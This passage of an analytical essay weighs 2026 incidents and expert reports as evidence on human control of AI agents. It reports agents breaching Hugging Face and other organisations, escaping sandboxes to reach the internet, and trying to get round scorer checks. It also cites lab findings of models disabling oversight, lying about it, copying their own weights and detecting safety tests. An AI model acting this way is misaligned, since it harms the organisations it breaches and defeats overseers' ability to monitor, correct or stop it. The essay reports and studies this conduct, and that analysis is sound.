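OpenAI's agents also got into four other services, which the company didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An earlier case, from June, came to light in September. An OpenAI agent had got past the controls on a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) says no patient records were found. OpenAI learned of the access in August, about two months after it happened.

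Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April, during tests that people had configured wrongly. One model's software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a model is told to attack a practice target and the test isn't properly sealed, the fault may lie more with the people than with the model's aims, so this case is weaker evidence about deference than the one at Hugging Face. But it is equally strong evidence against the premise that institutions will set up their safeguards correctly, and it comes from a company that takes pride in its caution.

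We can't tell from the incidents how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published a count of the runs in which nothing happened. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute is more useful for estimating that rate. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from 5% to 14%.

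Even the lower figure, 8% per run, would matter to a company that uses thousands of agents. In 50 independent runs, the chance of at least one unauthorised action would be about 98%.

The study is evidence against any argument for human control that depends on every agent behaving every time, but much weaker evidence against one that allows for some misbehaviour and relies on people to catch it. The rate of misbehaviour in the study is a poor guide to far more capable machines, since it could rise with their abilities or fall with better training.

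### How long did it take people to notice?

The dates of the incidents allow a rough test of Wiener's worry that people would notice too late.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations | from April | by 30 July |
| Medicare statistics website | June | August |
| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July |
| Internet access during OpenAI training | 20 September | the same day |

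Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then the attack was over. Activity had fallen sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. The present evidence doesn't show whether people stopped the attack, or whether they could have.

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work that seemed riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new monitoring also inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and passes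 anything suspicious to automated investigators.

The table seems to show that the time taken to notice incidents has fallen from months to hours, and part of this improvement is probably real. But the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. If an incident in September takes six months to discover, it won't appear until March, so the most recent incidents listed will always seem to have been noticed quickly. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review of past records that it began in July.

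This is the clearest evidence from 2026 against lasting control. It shows that people can be too slow to notice agents well below Good's standard of ultra-intelligence. Much of the delay came from gaps in monitoring that engineers know how to close, so it doesn't show that people are bound to be too slow. But a machine that understood the new monitoring could still look for ways round it, as the agents in July tried to get round what they took to be the scorer's checks.

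### Control that held

As far as anybody knows, people regained control every time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had taken part in it and withdrew researchers' access to it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the model could have prevented this. The agents were pursuing a good score, and staying switched on after their runs ended did not help them get one. Their shutdown is therefore only weak evidence that people could switch off a machine that has a long-term project and a reason to protect itself.

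The companies also halted some of their own work. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model's weights change according to how well its actions score) until 28 August. It wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

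A second halt came on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had set teams of agents to find ways out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

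OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit. METR and Redwood Research announced in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

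These decisions support the premise that somebody will order a halt even when it is expensive. The September decision would easily meet a three-day deadline. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted before the model reached the public, as defenders of good design and institutions predict.

But the companies halted training runs, tests and an unreleased model, which no customers depended on yet. OpenAI lost time, whereas the parcel company would have lost everything. There is still no example of a developer halting a system that many people relied on. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to restart. An 11-day halt is also easier to bear than a two-year halt while competitors carry on.

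Each halt came after people discovered a problem, and they had time to discover it because the machines did limited damage in the meantime. This evidence may not apply to a far more capable machine, because a company could be just as willing to halt it but discover the problem too late.

OpenAI's answer is to use AI models for security. It expects them to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as the models become more capable. Models that respond faster than people would shorten the delay that worried Wiener, but human control would then depend on whether those models are reliable. That is a concern because hundreds of agents that should have worked separately had just cooperated.

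### What do experts conclude?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the fullest review of the evidence before that summer. Bengio and colleagues think humans would lose control only if AI systems were capable enough, tended to use their capabilities harmfully, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity.

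Researchers judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level a loss of control would require. Most of the signs came from laboratory experiments. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of their actions. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to another server. But agents still lost track of long tasks, and when they misbehaved, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

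The attack on Hugging Face has made part of this out of date. Agents kept up a joint project for days, and new agents took over work from earlier ones. On 21 September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quoted Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's 40 experts found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control.

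Whether people lost control in July depends on the definition. The UN panel defines a loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For several days OpenAI probably couldn't do all three reliably, if only because it didn't know what was going on. OpenAI never lost control by the stricter definition in the February report, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

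The two assessments aren't independent, because Bengio led one and co-chairs the other. Speaking for himself, he has gone further, telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The panel as a whole is more cautious. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. In a preliminary report in July, it wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would not violate instructions, Rudaw reported.

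Experts also disagree about what the absence of a catastrophe shows. At a conference in New York in September, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, two organisations that work on AI safety, attributed it to chance or to the narrow aims of the models involved, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. The second explanation fits the agents in July, which seem to have aimed for little beyond a passing score. Other possible explanations are that agents at this level of ability can't do much more, or that people intervened. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect monitoring to find and prevent dangerous behaviour, or think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities.

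This year's evidence on the first of those expectations is mixed, since monitoring missed some incidents for weeks and caught another on the day it happened. The second, a "never" claim about ability, looks weaker than it did in February. Neither has been refuted, because nobody has seen how a far more capable machine behaves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would carry over to a real loss of control.

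Test results may also become harder to interpret. On 3 December the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* relayed a report in The Decoder that, according to OpenAI, its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If dangerous models can do this well, supervisors will learn almost nothing from a passed test. They could still learn from failures and from what agents do when they don't expect anyone to be watching. Most of what people learned about control in 2026 came from such unguarded behavior, and they often learned it late.
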